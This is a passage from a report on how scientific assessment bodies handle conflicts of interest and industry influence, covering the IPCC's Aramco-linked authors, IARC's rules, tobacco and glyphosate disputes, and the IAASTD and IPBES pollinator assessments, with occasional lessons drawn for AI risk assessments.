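Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting that schedule. They argued that more time would improve the science and help more countries take part. This is more than an excuse by oil producers, since Kenya and India have good reason to worry about the burden on their experts, but the delay suits oil producers too. On 4 December governments postponed the decision again, until their next in-person meeting. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said they needed to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready in time.

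### Aramco employees in the seventh assessment

Saudi Arabia nominated Babiker again for the seventh assessment. *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (Mathiesen, 2025) reports that critics called the nomination "political capture", while a Saudi spokesperson said the kingdom worked constructively to keep the IPCC's science rigorous. Babiker got the post that August (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). He will help run the chapter on policy analysis (Révolution Énergétique, *Le pétrole saoudien a-t-il infiltré les rangs du GIEC ?*).

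In September 2026 the Guardian and several other news organisations published an investigation of the mitigation group's 223 lead authors. According to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*, the journalists identified 20 cases that raised strong concerns about conflicts of interest, 11 of them involving Saudi Arabia. Haas and Denker, who took part in the investigation, count 29 authors with contacts in the oil and gas industry, a looser category.

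The cases vary a great deal:

- Diego Armando Moya Pinta has worked for Aramco since 2022 and is one of 14 lead authors of the chapter on energy systems. The IPCC lists him under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post.
- Five authors work at KAPSARC, a Saudi government-funded think tank on energy that the country's energy minister chairs.
- Hussein Hoteit, of a Saudi university, was finishing research on a carbon storage pilot when the IPCC appointed him. Aramco had conceived the pilot and given it substantial financial support. Hoteit denies any conflict and says that his employer fully funded his own research.
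- A few of the 20 cases have nothing to do with oil, and concern environmental campaigning or sustainable finance.

Moya Pinta's case is the most troubling, because the official list doesn't show that he works for an oil company. He may well have declared the job to the IPCC on the confidential form. When Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist who worked on the sixth assessment, asked Babiker over breakfast whether his own job was a conflict of interest, he replied that he had put it on the form (Rzeczpospolita's *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny?* retells the story). Steinberger told Truthout that filling in a form doesn't remove a conflict.

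The vice-chairs who help to evaluate authors' declarations can have ties of their own. Malak Al-Nory, one of the mitigation group's seven vice-chairs, is a senior adviser to the Saudi energy ministry and was part of the Saudi delegation at UN climate talks in June 2026. The policy requires vice-chairs to step aside from their own cases, but doesn't specify whether they must do so for a colleague or compatriot. The IPCC (2018) rules for the standing committee also exclude members with a close professional connection to the person under review.

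One of the group's two co-chairs, Joy Jacqueline Pereira, accepted a Malaysian prize in 2024 from a trust that Shell, Petronas and ExxonMobil founded, according to Bosmann-Delzon in *En el IPCC, el regalo envenenado del petróleo malasio para una copresidenta*. Executives of Petronas and Shell sit on the board that picks the winners. The prize used to be worth 500,000 ringgit (about €109,000), but the trust wouldn't disclose the current amount. A prize for past work is a weaker tie than a salary, but she received it a year after governments elected her, and a reasonable observer might want to know how the IPCC dealt with it.

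The IPCC answers that a professional affiliation isn't a conflict in itself, that large and diverse teams write the reports, and that the working group's vice-chairs could resolve every potential conflict that authors reported. It therefore referred no author to the standing committee. In March 2026 the committee told governments that it had identified no conflict of interest. It had held one meeting, where it reviewed 46 forms from elected officials and the annual reports of the working groups' bureaus (IPCC, 2026). The bureaus' reports covered the authors, so the committee was relying on the bureaus' own account of how they had handled the authors' forms.

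The bureau may have handled these cases well. Moya Pinta may have agreed to stay out of decisions on carbon capture, for instance. But the IPCC says the details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the bureau's decisions were careful.

### Should the IPCC publish the declarations?

The IPCC cites data protection law as a reason for keeping the forms confidential, and there are others. Its authors are volunteers, and some already receive abuse from people who reject climate science and would be eager to go through their finances. Authors may also be more candid on a form that only a few colleagues will read. The IPCC destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends.

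These reasons justify keeping some details private, but probably not everything. The European Commission publishes declarations from its AI panel, so data protection law needn't prevent publication if candidates know about it before they apply. Like the UN's AI panel, the IPCC has enough candidates to replace the few who might refuse.

The IPCC could publish each author's employers, consultancies and research funders, and keep the amounts and any family details confidential. That would have disclosed Moya Pinta's job at Aramco, which a team of journalists had to uncover. It would add little in Babiker's case, because his employer is already well known. There it would be more useful to publish the bureau's decision, which outsiders can't see, including any passages he has to leave to others.

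The IPCC said in September that it had no process under way to amend the policy. The IPCC (2026) also announced that in March governments had postponed their regular review of its principles and procedures. Governments make such decisions by consensus, so any change would need Saudi Arabia's agreement.

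## Cancer assessments at IARC: companies as observers

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), is much stricter about industry involvement than the IPCC. A scientist with a financial stake in a substance can't help decide whether it causes cancer, and a company's representative can do little more than watch. These rules have kept companies from writing IARC's findings, but not from influencing how governments and the public interpret them. Tobacco companies spent years trying to discredit an IARC study of second-hand smoke. IARC's 2015 finding on the weedkiller glyphosate conflicts with those of two other bodies, both of which used manufacturers' confidential research.

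### Who may write, speak and decide

Since the 1970s, IARC has published monographs on agents that might cause cancer, from chemicals to occupations. A new working group of scientists meets for about eight days to finish each volume. It places each agent in one of four groups: carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). The classification reflects the strength of the evidence that an agent causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking kills far more people.

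IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the programme's rulebook, gives different rights to five kinds of participant.

| Participant | Drafts text | Joins discussions | Helps decide the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Only on how people are exposed | Yes | No |
| Representative of a health agency | No | When a chair allows it | No |
| Observer | No | When a chair allows it | No |
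| IARC staff | When a chair asks | Yes | Only to explain the rules |

An invited specialist has knowledge that the group needs but also a conflict of interest. The ozone panel can similarly let a recused engineer answer questions. IARC decides the person's status before the meeting and publishes it, so outsiders know who was restricted.

Every participant fills in a WHO form covering jobs, consulting, research funding, work as an expert witness and public statements on the subject. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests, and anyone who knows of an undeclared tie can report it. The IPCC has no such step, which is partly why journalists had to discover that one of its energy authors worked for Saudi Aramco.

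IARC also restricts how scientists handle their own research. Someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary, and whoever leads the discussion of the study must also be unconnected with it. The same rule would have been appropriate for the Greenpeace author at the IPCC.

IARC has tightened its rules for observers. IARC (2011) already forbade observers to lobby participants before or during a meeting, send them papers or buy them drinks. The current guidelines, updated in March 2026, also ban such contact after the meeting and stop observers from sitting with the experts, even at lunch. Observers may not speak while the group is evaluating the evidence. If an observer breaks the rules, IARC can also bar the observer's organisation from future meetings.

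Industry often attends through consultants. IARC's *List of Participants* (2018) discloses that the American Beverage Association paid for a consultant to observe the 2018 advisory group meeting on revising the Preamble. IARC's *Short List of Participants* (2024) shows that both observers at the 2024 meeting on which agents to assess next came from consultancies. The public can learn little from a consultancy's name, so it is more useful to disclose who pays for the consultant to attend.

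### Evidence that anyone can read

For its findings on cancer, IARC generally reviews only studies that have been published or accepted by a journal. It can also use other material, such as government reports and doctoral theses, if it is final and public. A company can't show the working group a confidential study, however good it is.

This excludes many studies of pesticides and medicines, because manufacturers must test these products before selling them and often never publish the results. In 2019 IARC therefore added a procedure for inviting regulators, and companies through their regulators, to make such studies public by a deadline. The working group will consider a study only if there is enough detail to judge its quality and to check whether the company reported its results selectively.

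An AI assessment that followed IARC's rule couldn't use the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report. It could still use most of what the International AI Safety Report cites from developers, because the rule concerns whether a study is public, not who paid for it.

### The campaign against the second-hand smoke study

In 1988 IARC began a study of whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in people who have never smoked. This was original research, separate from the monographs. Researchers at 12 centres in seven European countries compared 650 lung cancer patients with 1,542 people who did not have the disease.

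*Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) uses internal company documents from American lawsuits to show how the industry responded to IARC's study. Philip Morris feared that the results would lead to smoking restrictions across Europe. The study cost $2 million over ten years, while Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in one year on its campaign against it and up to $4 million on research.

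WHO commissioned its own inquiry into the tobacco companies. WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) describes how Philip Morris formed a task force with five competitors in 1993. The companies first considered putting pressure on IARC's budget through its donor countries, but gave up when they found little chance of success. They then tried several other approaches:

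- They sent consultants to talk to IARC's researchers, often without revealing who was paying. The researchers knew one of these consultants, Giuseppe Lojacono, only as a colleague and former professor of public health.
- They paid for studies that would attribute the cancers to diet or other causes, and planned to publicise them through third parties.
- They promoted "good epidemiological practices", in the hope that these would tell governments to ignore any increase in risk smaller than a doubling. The rule would have dismissed nearly all the research on second-hand smoke and lung cancer.
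- They prepared journalists and officials for the results.

The consultants learned a good deal. One told Philip Morris in July 1993, five years before publication, that exposed non-smokers seemed to have a 20–30% higher risk. But the study's coordinator, Paolo Boffetta, told the inquiry that consultants had exaggerated or invented some of their reports. This is plausible, since they were paid for inside information.

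None of this seems to have changed the study. The final estimate, published in 1998, was that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, in line with earlier research. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 7% decrease to a 44% increase, so the result was not statistically significant.

The industry had the most success with the press. British American Tobacco leaked the results to the Sunday Telegraph, according to The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*, and the Telegraph reported that passive smoking did not cause cancer. The story treated a study too small to settle the question as if it had found no effect. WHO and IARC called the story false and misleading, but it spread anyway. In Bangladesh, British American Tobacco sent it to a newspaper that refused cigarette advertisements.

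The study's design and analysis survived a well-funded attack, which suggests that excluding companies does some good. IARC also had weak defences at the time. It had no written policy on what its researchers could tell outsiders, and they may not have known to be suspicious. The companies' plans for a future monograph included seeking observer status and pressing for a "balanced" working group. They failed to stop the monograph, and in 2002 an IARC working group placed second-hand smoke in Group 1.

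A second case in the inquiry is more worrying because the industry's consultant was also working for WHO. In the early 1990s a tobacco research organisation, CORESTA, wanted to keep certain fungicides available to tobacco growers. It paid Gaston Vettorazzi, a former WHO pesticide official, nearly $100,000 over two years while he reviewed pesticides for WHO and advised the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues. WHO runs this meeting with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and the meeting's experts set safe intake levels. Neither WHO nor these experts knew about the payments.

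In 1993 the meeting reached a conclusion consistent with Vettorazzi's reports and more favourable to the fungicides than that of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). WHO's investigators couldn't tell whether he had influenced the conclusion, because almost no record of the discussion existed. They recommended keeping detailed minutes of all such meetings.

### What Article 5.3 does

The inquiry made 58 recommendations. A key one, according to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), was that WHO should formally vet experts and advisers for conflicts of interest. A spokeswoman for one of the companies told CBS News that the company didn't understand what the report was meant to achieve and wanted to end the atmosphere of "argument and allegation".

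Governments went further in the 2003 WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 describe the conflict between the industry and public health as irreconcilable. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary, in public where possible, and to refuse partnerships and gifts.

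Article 5.3 covers government policy, not scientific assessments, and it doesn't ban contact. It also hasn't ended the lobbying. *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO* (Ngo, 2013) reports that Thomas Zeltner, who led the 2000 inquiry, said 13 years later that little had changed. But the treaty gives officials a legal reason to refuse a meeting.

A similar article for AI would be hard to justify now. Governments could treat tobacco companies as adversaries because cigarettes kill a large share of the people who use them as intended, and because by 2003 scientists needed little from the manufacturers. AI has large benefits as well as risks, and developers still hold much of the evidence about both. But AI companies could easily repeat some of the tobacco industry's tactics, such as paying for studies through a third party or promoting a standard of proof that no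 study of AI risk could meet.

### Three findings on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto introduced in the 1970s. Bayer, a German company, bought Monsanto in 2018 and now sells Roundup. In 2015 and 2016, IARC, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the FAO/WHO pesticide meeting each assessed whether glyphosate causes cancer.

| | IARC | EFSA | FAO/WHO pesticide meeting |
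|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2015 | November 2015 | May 2016 |
| Main question | Can it cause cancer? | Can it cause cancer, and is it safe to use? | Is it safe as a residue in food? |
| Substance | Pure glyphosate and products such as Roundup | Mainly pure glyphosate | Mainly pure glyphosate |
| Confidential company studies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through diet |

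People often attribute the disagreement to the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause cancer, while a risk is the probability that it will do so at a given exposure. In *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, Kabat (2019) criticises IARC for considering evidence of possible harm even when it is irrelevant to the amounts people encounter. IARC answers that exposure may be widespread and that its level is unknown in many populations.

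The distinction can reconcile IARC's conclusion with that of the FAO/WHO meeting, which considered only diet. A farmworker who sprays glyphosate all season is exposed to far more of it than someone who eats bread made from treated wheat, so both conclusions could be right. But the distinction doesn't reconcile IARC's conclusion with EFSA's, because EFSA also reached a conclusion about hazard.

The choice of substance explains more of that disagreement. Roundup also contains chemicals that help glyphosate get into plants and may themselves be toxic. EFSA mainly assessed pure glyphosate and left individual products to national regulators. IARC gave weight to tests of the products, which are what farmers spray.

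The two bodies also interpreted some of the same experiments differently. In several studies of mice, certain tumours became more common as the dose rose. IARC's working group treated these trends as evidence that the substance could cause cancer. EFSA discounted them because no single dosed group differed significantly from the undosed group, and because untreated mice in other experiments had developed similar numbers of tumours. Statisticians can defend either approach, so each body could have reached its conclusion without a conflict of interest.

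Many people were confused when two parts of WHO appeared to contradict each other. IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), which went to its governing council in May 2026, gives IARC the job of identifying hazards and WHO's headquarters the job of analysing the risk from particular exposures and recommending how to manage it. This should make the next disagreement easier to explain, but it won't affect disputes over which studies to trust.

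### Published studies and company studies

The remaining difference is who produced the evidence. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares the evidence that IARC and the EPA used on genotoxicity (damage to DNA that can lead to cancer). The EPA, like EFSA, considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer and receives confidential studies from manufacturers.

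| Evidence | Share of tests that found damage |
|---|---|
| Tests in IARC's main tables, mostly from published studies | 70% (83 of 118) |
| Unpublished tests that companies commissioned, in the EPA's main tables | About 1% |

This gap is far larger than the one Cochrane found in drug trials, so sponsorship is probably not the only cause. Companies mostly tested pure glyphosate and often repeated the standard tests that regulators require. Many of the published studies tested Roundup-type products or used newer methods. Academics may also find it easier to publish a study that finds damage than one that finds none.

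Benbrook acknowledges the difference in substance and adds that the EPA concentrated on the general public's diet, whereas IARC also considered workers and other people with high exposure. The counts can't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap. Benbrook has been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. Anyone can check his counts, because both agencies published their tables, but the tie is relevant when weighing his interpretation.

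Regulators see IARC's rule as a weakness. In a 2019 decision quoted in Bayer's *EPA and Other Regulators' Assessments of IARC*, the EPA called its own evaluation "more robust" because IARC considered only published data. The EPA used 15 animal studies of cancer, while IARC used eight. The Environmental Working Group, an American campaign group, objects that the EPA left out more than half of the 118 genotoxicity tests that IARC considered (*EPA Ignored Scientific Research Showing Monsanto's Glyphosate Causes Cancer*).

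Both criticisms have merit. IARC's working group knew that more company studies existed, because a 2015 review article with a Monsanto co-author had summarised them. It decided that the summaries gave too little information to evaluate the studies. Regulators who had the full reports could evaluate them, but until recently independent scientists had no way to verify the regulators' conclusions.

IARC's rule against using unpublished data also kept out academic research. Aaron Blair, the epidemiologist who chaired the 2015 meeting, knew of unpublished results from a large American study of people who apply pesticides. The results showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most concerned the group. In 2017, Reuters reported Blair's testimony that the data would have lowered IARC's estimate of the risk. He also defended leaving the data out, since IARC's rules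 required it.

The researchers published their results that November. IARC's finding relied mainly on evidence from animals and of DNA damage, and its working group already considered the evidence in humans "limited", so including the results might not have changed the classification. Still, it is awkward for an assessment when its chair knows of a major study that readers don't. IARC could at least list important unpublished studies and commit to revisiting the question when they are published.

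### The specialist who worked for plaintiffs' lawyers

IARC's finding prompted tens of thousands of lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancer, and in 2020 Bayer agreed to pay roughly $10 billion to settle most of them. Lawyers and their experts can therefore profit from a finding against a product, just as the manufacturer can profit from a finding in its favour.

Christopher Portier, an American statistician, attended the 2015 meeting as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group. Less than three weeks after the meeting he signed a consulting contract with a law firm that was preparing claims against Monsanto. He later testified that plaintiffs' firms had paid him about $160,000. During the same period he organised scientists to criticise EFSA's conclusion.

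Portier replied that the first contract was about mobile phones, that he had done no paid work on glyphosate before the meeting, and that nobody had paid him to criticise EFSA. He attended the meeting as an invited specialist, a role that did not include drafting text on the cancer data or taking part in the evaluation, according to IARC's participant list.

That answers the charge that he wrote the finding, but not every concern. In 2014 he chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review, and invited specialists can speak in discussions. In its current Preamble, IARC also tells working group members to avoid related paid work until it publishes the full volume, but this rule doesn't mention invited specialists. IARC could easily extend it to them, since it has already judged their outside interests to be a problem.

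Critics think the problem goes beyond Portier. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American group that litigates for free enterprise, argues that IARC is determined to exclude anyone with industry ties but tolerates ties to campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers. In a monograph for the foundation, Schachtman (2026) also objects to scientists judging questions they have already published on, and calls for a "team of rivals".

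IARC does ask about work as an expert witness and about public positions, but it's hard to check whether it treats these interests as seriously as a company salary, because it doesn't publish its reasons for each decision. The foundation is also right that outsiders can't see the drafts. IARC withholds them because they could mislead readers about what the group finally agreed. It could still release them once a volume is out, as the IPCC does after each report.

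A team of rivals would suit disputes between scientific schools. It would work less well with Monsanto's experts and the plaintiffs' experts, since both would have money at stake and IARC might end up with two legal briefs instead of an assessment.

Monsanto's observer at the meeting was the British epidemiologist Tom Sorahan. He emailed the company afterwards to say that, in his opinion, IARC had followed its guidelines, and the email became public through the lawsuits. Monsanto still called the finding "junk science". A company can attack a process even if its own observer thinks it was fair. But Sorahan's email exists only because Monsanto had an observer, and it is better evidence of fairness than any statement from IARC itself.

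In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, Infante describes the attacks after the glyphosate finding as a campaign to discredit IARC and cut its funding, with help from members of the US Congress, and argues that scientists without conflicts of interest should settle such disputes. The lawsuits make those scientists harder to find, because both sides hire many of the people who know the subject best.

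### The chair with ties to an industry-funded institute

The FAO/WHO meeting had the opposite problem, because its leaders had ties to industry. Its chair in 2016, the British toxicologist Alan Boobis, also chaired the board of trustees of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit research organisation funded by food and chemical companies. The meeting's co-chair, Angelo Moretto, also had a role in ILSI's network. The Guardian reported that ILSI had received more than $1 million in 2012 from Monsanto and CropLife International, a pesticide industry association.

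Boobis replied that he was an unpaid trustee from the public sector. WHO said it had reviewed the experts' interests under its rules. Nobody showed that Boobis had favoured Monsanto, but a reasonable observer might well see a conflict when the chair of a glyphosate assessment also leads an organisation that Monsanto helps fund.

WHO had particular reason to be careful about ILSI. In 2001, BMJ's *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* reported that ILSI had taken $40,000 from a Philip Morris vice-president in 1993 and that a representative of another tobacco company had joined one of its scientific committees. A senior WHO official said at the time that ILSI's activities suggested an attempt to undermine WHO's tobacco policy.

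IARC and WHO both ask experts to declare such ties, but WHO let Boobis chair the meeting, while IARC would probably have made him an invited specialist at most. Copying another body's disclosure form therefore achieves little unless officials also agree on which answers should disqualify someone.

### The retraction of a safety review

In 2000 the toxicologists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Regulators and researchers cited it for 25 years. The journal retracted it in late November 2025.

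The journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, gave several reasons. The review's conclusions on cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies were available. Documents from the lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had written parts of it without being named as authors, and that the company may have paid the listed authors. In a 2015 email, a Monsanto scientist proposed that the company write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that it had handled the 2000 review the same way.

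Bayer says the review's acknowledgements mentioned Monsanto's help, and that Monsanto's scientists did too little to count as authors. The acknowledgements did thank several Monsanto employees for scientific support, but they did not disclose that those employees may have written some of the text.

The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and it probably wouldn't have changed the European finding. When the emails emerged in 2017, EFSA said its experts had used the original studies and given little weight to reviews. IARC's rules also offer some protection, since they allow staff to exclude review articles that contain no original data. The paper probably most influenced people who couldn't see the company studies and had to trust a summary.

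AI assessments cite many papers that developers' employees openly co-wrote. Readers can take an employee's involvement into account only if the employee is named. A declaration of interests should therefore state whether anyone unnamed helped draft a paper, as well as who paid for it.

### Making company studies public

The EU has since found a way to use company studies without keeping them secret. In 2019 its General Court ruled that EFSA was wrong to withhold glyphosate studies from members of the European Parliament and a campaigner, because the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Under a law that took effect in 2021, EFSA now publishes the studies that companies submit with new applications, except for details that legally qualify as confidential. Companies must also register studies before they begin.

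If other regulators did this, IARC could assess most company research on pesticides under its existing rule. The manufacturers would still design and pay for the tests, but scientists who distrusted them could re-analyse the data.

Governments could require AI developers to register safety tests in the same way and publish the results when they release a model. Some results would have to stay private because, unlike a study of tumours in mice, a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack or a biological weapon could help somebody repeat it. For the most hazardous tests, assessors could at least learn from the register that a test took place and ask why they can't see the result.

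## Agriculture and pollinators: companies that left and companies that stayed

Pesticide and seed companies helped run a large assessment of agriculture that ended in 2008. They disliked the draft's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops, so they left a few months before governments approved the report. Their walkout hurt the report's reputation but doesn't seem to have changed its findings. Eight years later, two scientists from the same industry helped write an assessment of bees and other pollinators, and stayed to the end. That report included evidence against insecticides that the two scientists' employers sold.

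### A board with seats for companies

The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) began the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) in 2002, after talks with biotechnology, pesticide and seed companies and then with campaign groups. The Bank originally wanted help forming a policy on GM crops, according to its own evaluation unit's review, *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010). Campaign groups pushed for a wider scope, and the assessment grew to cover agricultural technology in general and farmers' local knowledge. Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, directed the work.

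A bureau of 60 members and two co-chairs governed the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD). Governments had 30 seats, international institutions eight, and consumer groups four. Companies, campaign groups and farm producers had six each. Weltagrarbericht's *Annex E*, the final report's bureau list, includes people from Syngenta, BASF and Unilever in the companies' seats and from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth in the campaign groups' seats.

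The bureau was unbalanced despite the equal numbers. The World Bank's evaluators thought that only one of the six producers, who might have been allies for the companies, could be expected to speak even partly for intensive crop farming. *Global Engagements with Global Assessments* (Scoones, 2008) notes that one seat belonged to the international federation of organic farming movements. Governments voted on the major issues and approved the final summaries line by line, so the bureau's most important power was probably its say over who wrote the report.

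Governments, companies and campaign groups could nominate authors, and individuals could nominate themselves. Bureau members based in Washington reviewed the CVs with World Bank staff and sent names to the full bureau, which could reject a candidate only if four members objected. Some members later complained that they had too little time to consider individual names. About 400 experts took part in a personal capacity, mostly without pay from the project. The lack of pay favoured people with a supportive employer or a cause. In 2004, the North American branch of the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, called widely for sympathetic people to get involved.

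One person told the World Bank's evaluators that the process had been "a battle for control of the pen". It seems fairly clear that the campaign groups thought they had won. In an earlier survey of participants, 8% of those from campaign groups rated the selection of authors below average, compared with 46% of those from international research centres and technical agencies.

### The draft on GM crops

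*Deserting the hungry?* (2008), an editorial in Nature, describes the draft as "decidedly lukewarm" about GM crops. The summary gave more space to their risks than to their benefits and called the evidence for high yields inconclusive. It also warned that promoting biotechnology could strengthen the industry's hold on agricultural research in developing countries. *Les semenciers se retirent de la lutte contre la faim* (Meunier, 2008) adds that the draft raised concerns that patents might discourage farmers from saving seed and that farmers might suffer losses if GM plants contaminated their crops.

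Nature considered the chapter on biotechnology over-cautious and unbalanced, but did not regard its position as fringe. The journal pointed out that most agricultural scientists already accepted that biotechnology could not end hunger by itself.

### Two accounts of the walkout

CropLife International, the trade association for pesticide and biotechnology companies, wrote to the head of the FAO on 26 October 2007 to dissociate itself from the project, according to GM Freeze's *Don't be taken in by GM hype*. The news broke in January 2008. Accounts differ on which companies left. Nature named Monsanto and Syngenta, and Adam (2008) added BASF in the Guardian. But Scoones found that Monsanto had not been directly involved, and the final bureau list marks only Syngenta's member as resigned.

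CropLife told Nature that its members could not get industry's perspectives into the drafts, and that it might return if the other participants became more even-handed. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist who had written the synthesis on biotechnology with four others, explained her departure in New Scientist. In the passage Scoones quotes, she complained of "blatant disregard for the benefits of existing technologies" and wrote that social science had replaced scientific analysis.

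Industry representatives also complained that authors had ignored reviewers' comments and left out studies favourable to biotechnology, and that people with strong agendas could devote far more time to the chapters than anyone else. The World Bank's evaluators found some complaints justified, especially those about how the organisers chose participants.

Keith's co-authors remember it differently. In a letter to Nature Biotechnology, which appears in GMWatch's *Nature Biotechnology slammed over IAASTD* (2008), Jack Heinemann of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand wrote that the group had agreed to let the industry author lead the first draft. The draft arrived three weeks late, two weeks before the deadline. Heinemann described it as a mixture of excerpts from a few parts of the main report and new opinions that nobody had reviewed. The secretariat extended the deadlines, but he says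 the industry still contributed nothing substantial. Angelika Hilbeck, another co-author, wrote in *The IAASTD report and some of its fallout* that she could not recall a single discussion with Keith and first learned of her objections from New Scientist.

Heinemann and Hilbeck were defending their own work, but Scoones also reports that months of stalling frustrated the writing teams. The companies may have faced an unsympathetic group of authors and also made poor use of their place in it. Syngenta's scientist had the chance to write the first draft of the passage that mattered most to her employer, a greater opportunity than any frontier AI developer has had in the International AI Safety Report.

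### Approval without the companies

Of the 61 governments represented at the Johannesburg meeting in April 2008, 58 approved the global summary and the executive summary of the synthesis report, though a few, including Britain, did so only after the meeting. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve the global summary. An annex to the published version records their reservations about its balance and its treatment of GM crops and trade.

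The final text remained cautious about GM crops but didn't reject them. *The public is proved right* (Wakeford, 2008) quotes the text's finding that some GM crops showed "highly variable yield gains in some places and declines in others". Some campaign groups celebrated as if the text had rejected the technology, and their press release announced that industrial agriculture was "a concept of the past".

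### What the departure cost the report

The report probably lost little evidence when the companies left. The draft had taken its cautious line while they were still involved, and they had had about three years to bring forward studies. Authors could still cite published research on GM crops after Syngenta left. Hilbeck's stronger claim, that no important evidence was missing, is harder to accept. The World Bank's evaluators thought the assessment underestimated what new technologies might achieve over its 50-year horizon. A group of public-sector biotechnology researchers also criticised the draft in an open letter, according to ISAAA's *PRRI Releases Open Letter to IAASTD*. Any gaps opened before the walkout, but the walkout removed the people with the strongest motive to point them out.

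The walkout's damage to the report's reputation is easier to see. Nature predicted "a blow to the credibility of an important scientific assessment" if the companies stayed away. A later Nature article, reproduced in GMWatch's *Nature on IAASTD and bangmfood*, said the effort "fell apart" when industry left, although most governments went on to approve the result. *Food Fight*, an academic study of the assessment, treats the assessment as a failure and a cautionary tale. Hilbeck thinks the walkout hurt the industry's credibility instead, and may have helped the report with people who had expected companies to control it. Both effects are plausible, since the two audiences started with opposite suspicions.

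Governments and research bodies made little use of the report. By 2010 the World Bank's evaluators judged its influence modest at best internationally and negligible within countries. They gave several reasons unrelated to Syngenta: the findings were too general, the publisher kept the full reports off the web for six months, and the secretariat closed without a proper plan to spread the results. *Independent Evaluation of IAASTD* (Elliott, Trigo and colleagues, 2009) listed the loss of the industry donor as a risk to the report's impact. CropLife, which had helped pay for the assessment, threatened to stop but agreed to provide the rest of its money.

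Opinions of the report also varied with respondents' affiliations. In the 2009 survey, 83% of respondents from campaign and civil society groups found it at least useful in discussions with policymakers, compared with 27% of those from international research centres and technical agencies. The research centres ran much of the science that the report was meant to redirect, so their indifference probably mattered more than Syngenta's absence.

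### Company authors on the pollinator report

Watson later became a vice-chair of IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity platform, which chose pollinators as the subject of its first thematic assessment. CropLife nominated two of the authors. IPBES's *Experts* lists both as lead authors:

- Christian Maus of Bayer CropScience worked on chapter 1, the background to pollination and food production.
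- Helen Thompson of Syngenta worked on chapter 2, which covers the causes of change in pollinator populations, including pesticides.

Thompson's role was the more sensitive of the two. Bayer and Syngenta made the leading neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through a plant and can reach its pollen and nectar. The EU restricted three of them in 2013 to protect bees, and both companies were challenging the restrictions in court while their employees worked on the assessment. Thompson was one of ten authors responsible for the chapter, and none of the four who coordinated it worked for a company.

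*Publishing*, a letter to Nature by Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs (December 2014), called for rules on who may write biodiversity reports. According to Duperray, Hrabanski and Oubenal (2017), in *First thematic assessment on pollination*, many scientists considered the two appointments a conflict of interest that endangered IPBES's credibility. Others welcomed a different kind of knowledge, or thought that company authors would help the findings reach people inside the pesticide industry. Van der Sluijs had firm views of his own and later called for a worldwide end to the routine preventive use of neonicotinoids, but this is a strong opinion rather than a financial interest, and it doesn't weaken the case for rules.

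Anne Larigauderie (2015) replied for IPBES with *Pollinator assessment*, published in the same journal in January. IPBES kept both authors. That month its member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which they did not have when they chose the authors. The policy uses the same broad definition of a conflict as the IPCC's earlier one. UNEP's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* describes a dedicated body to oversee the process as a common element of such policies. A Syngenta employee assessing the effects of pesticides would seem to meet the definition. Since Thompson remained a lead author, IPBES either disagreed or found a way to manage the conflict, and explaining which would have helped its case.

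### What the report said about neonicotinoids

*Summary for policymakers of the assessment report* (Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues, 2016), which governments approved in February 2016, states that neonicotinoids can kill bees or harm them in less obvious ways, and that there is some evidence of damage to pollination. It cites a then-recent study in which the chemicals reduced the survival and reproduction of wild pollinators at the levels found in real fields. It describes the evidence on managed honeybee colonies as conflicting and leaves open how harm to individual insects affects whole populations over the long term.

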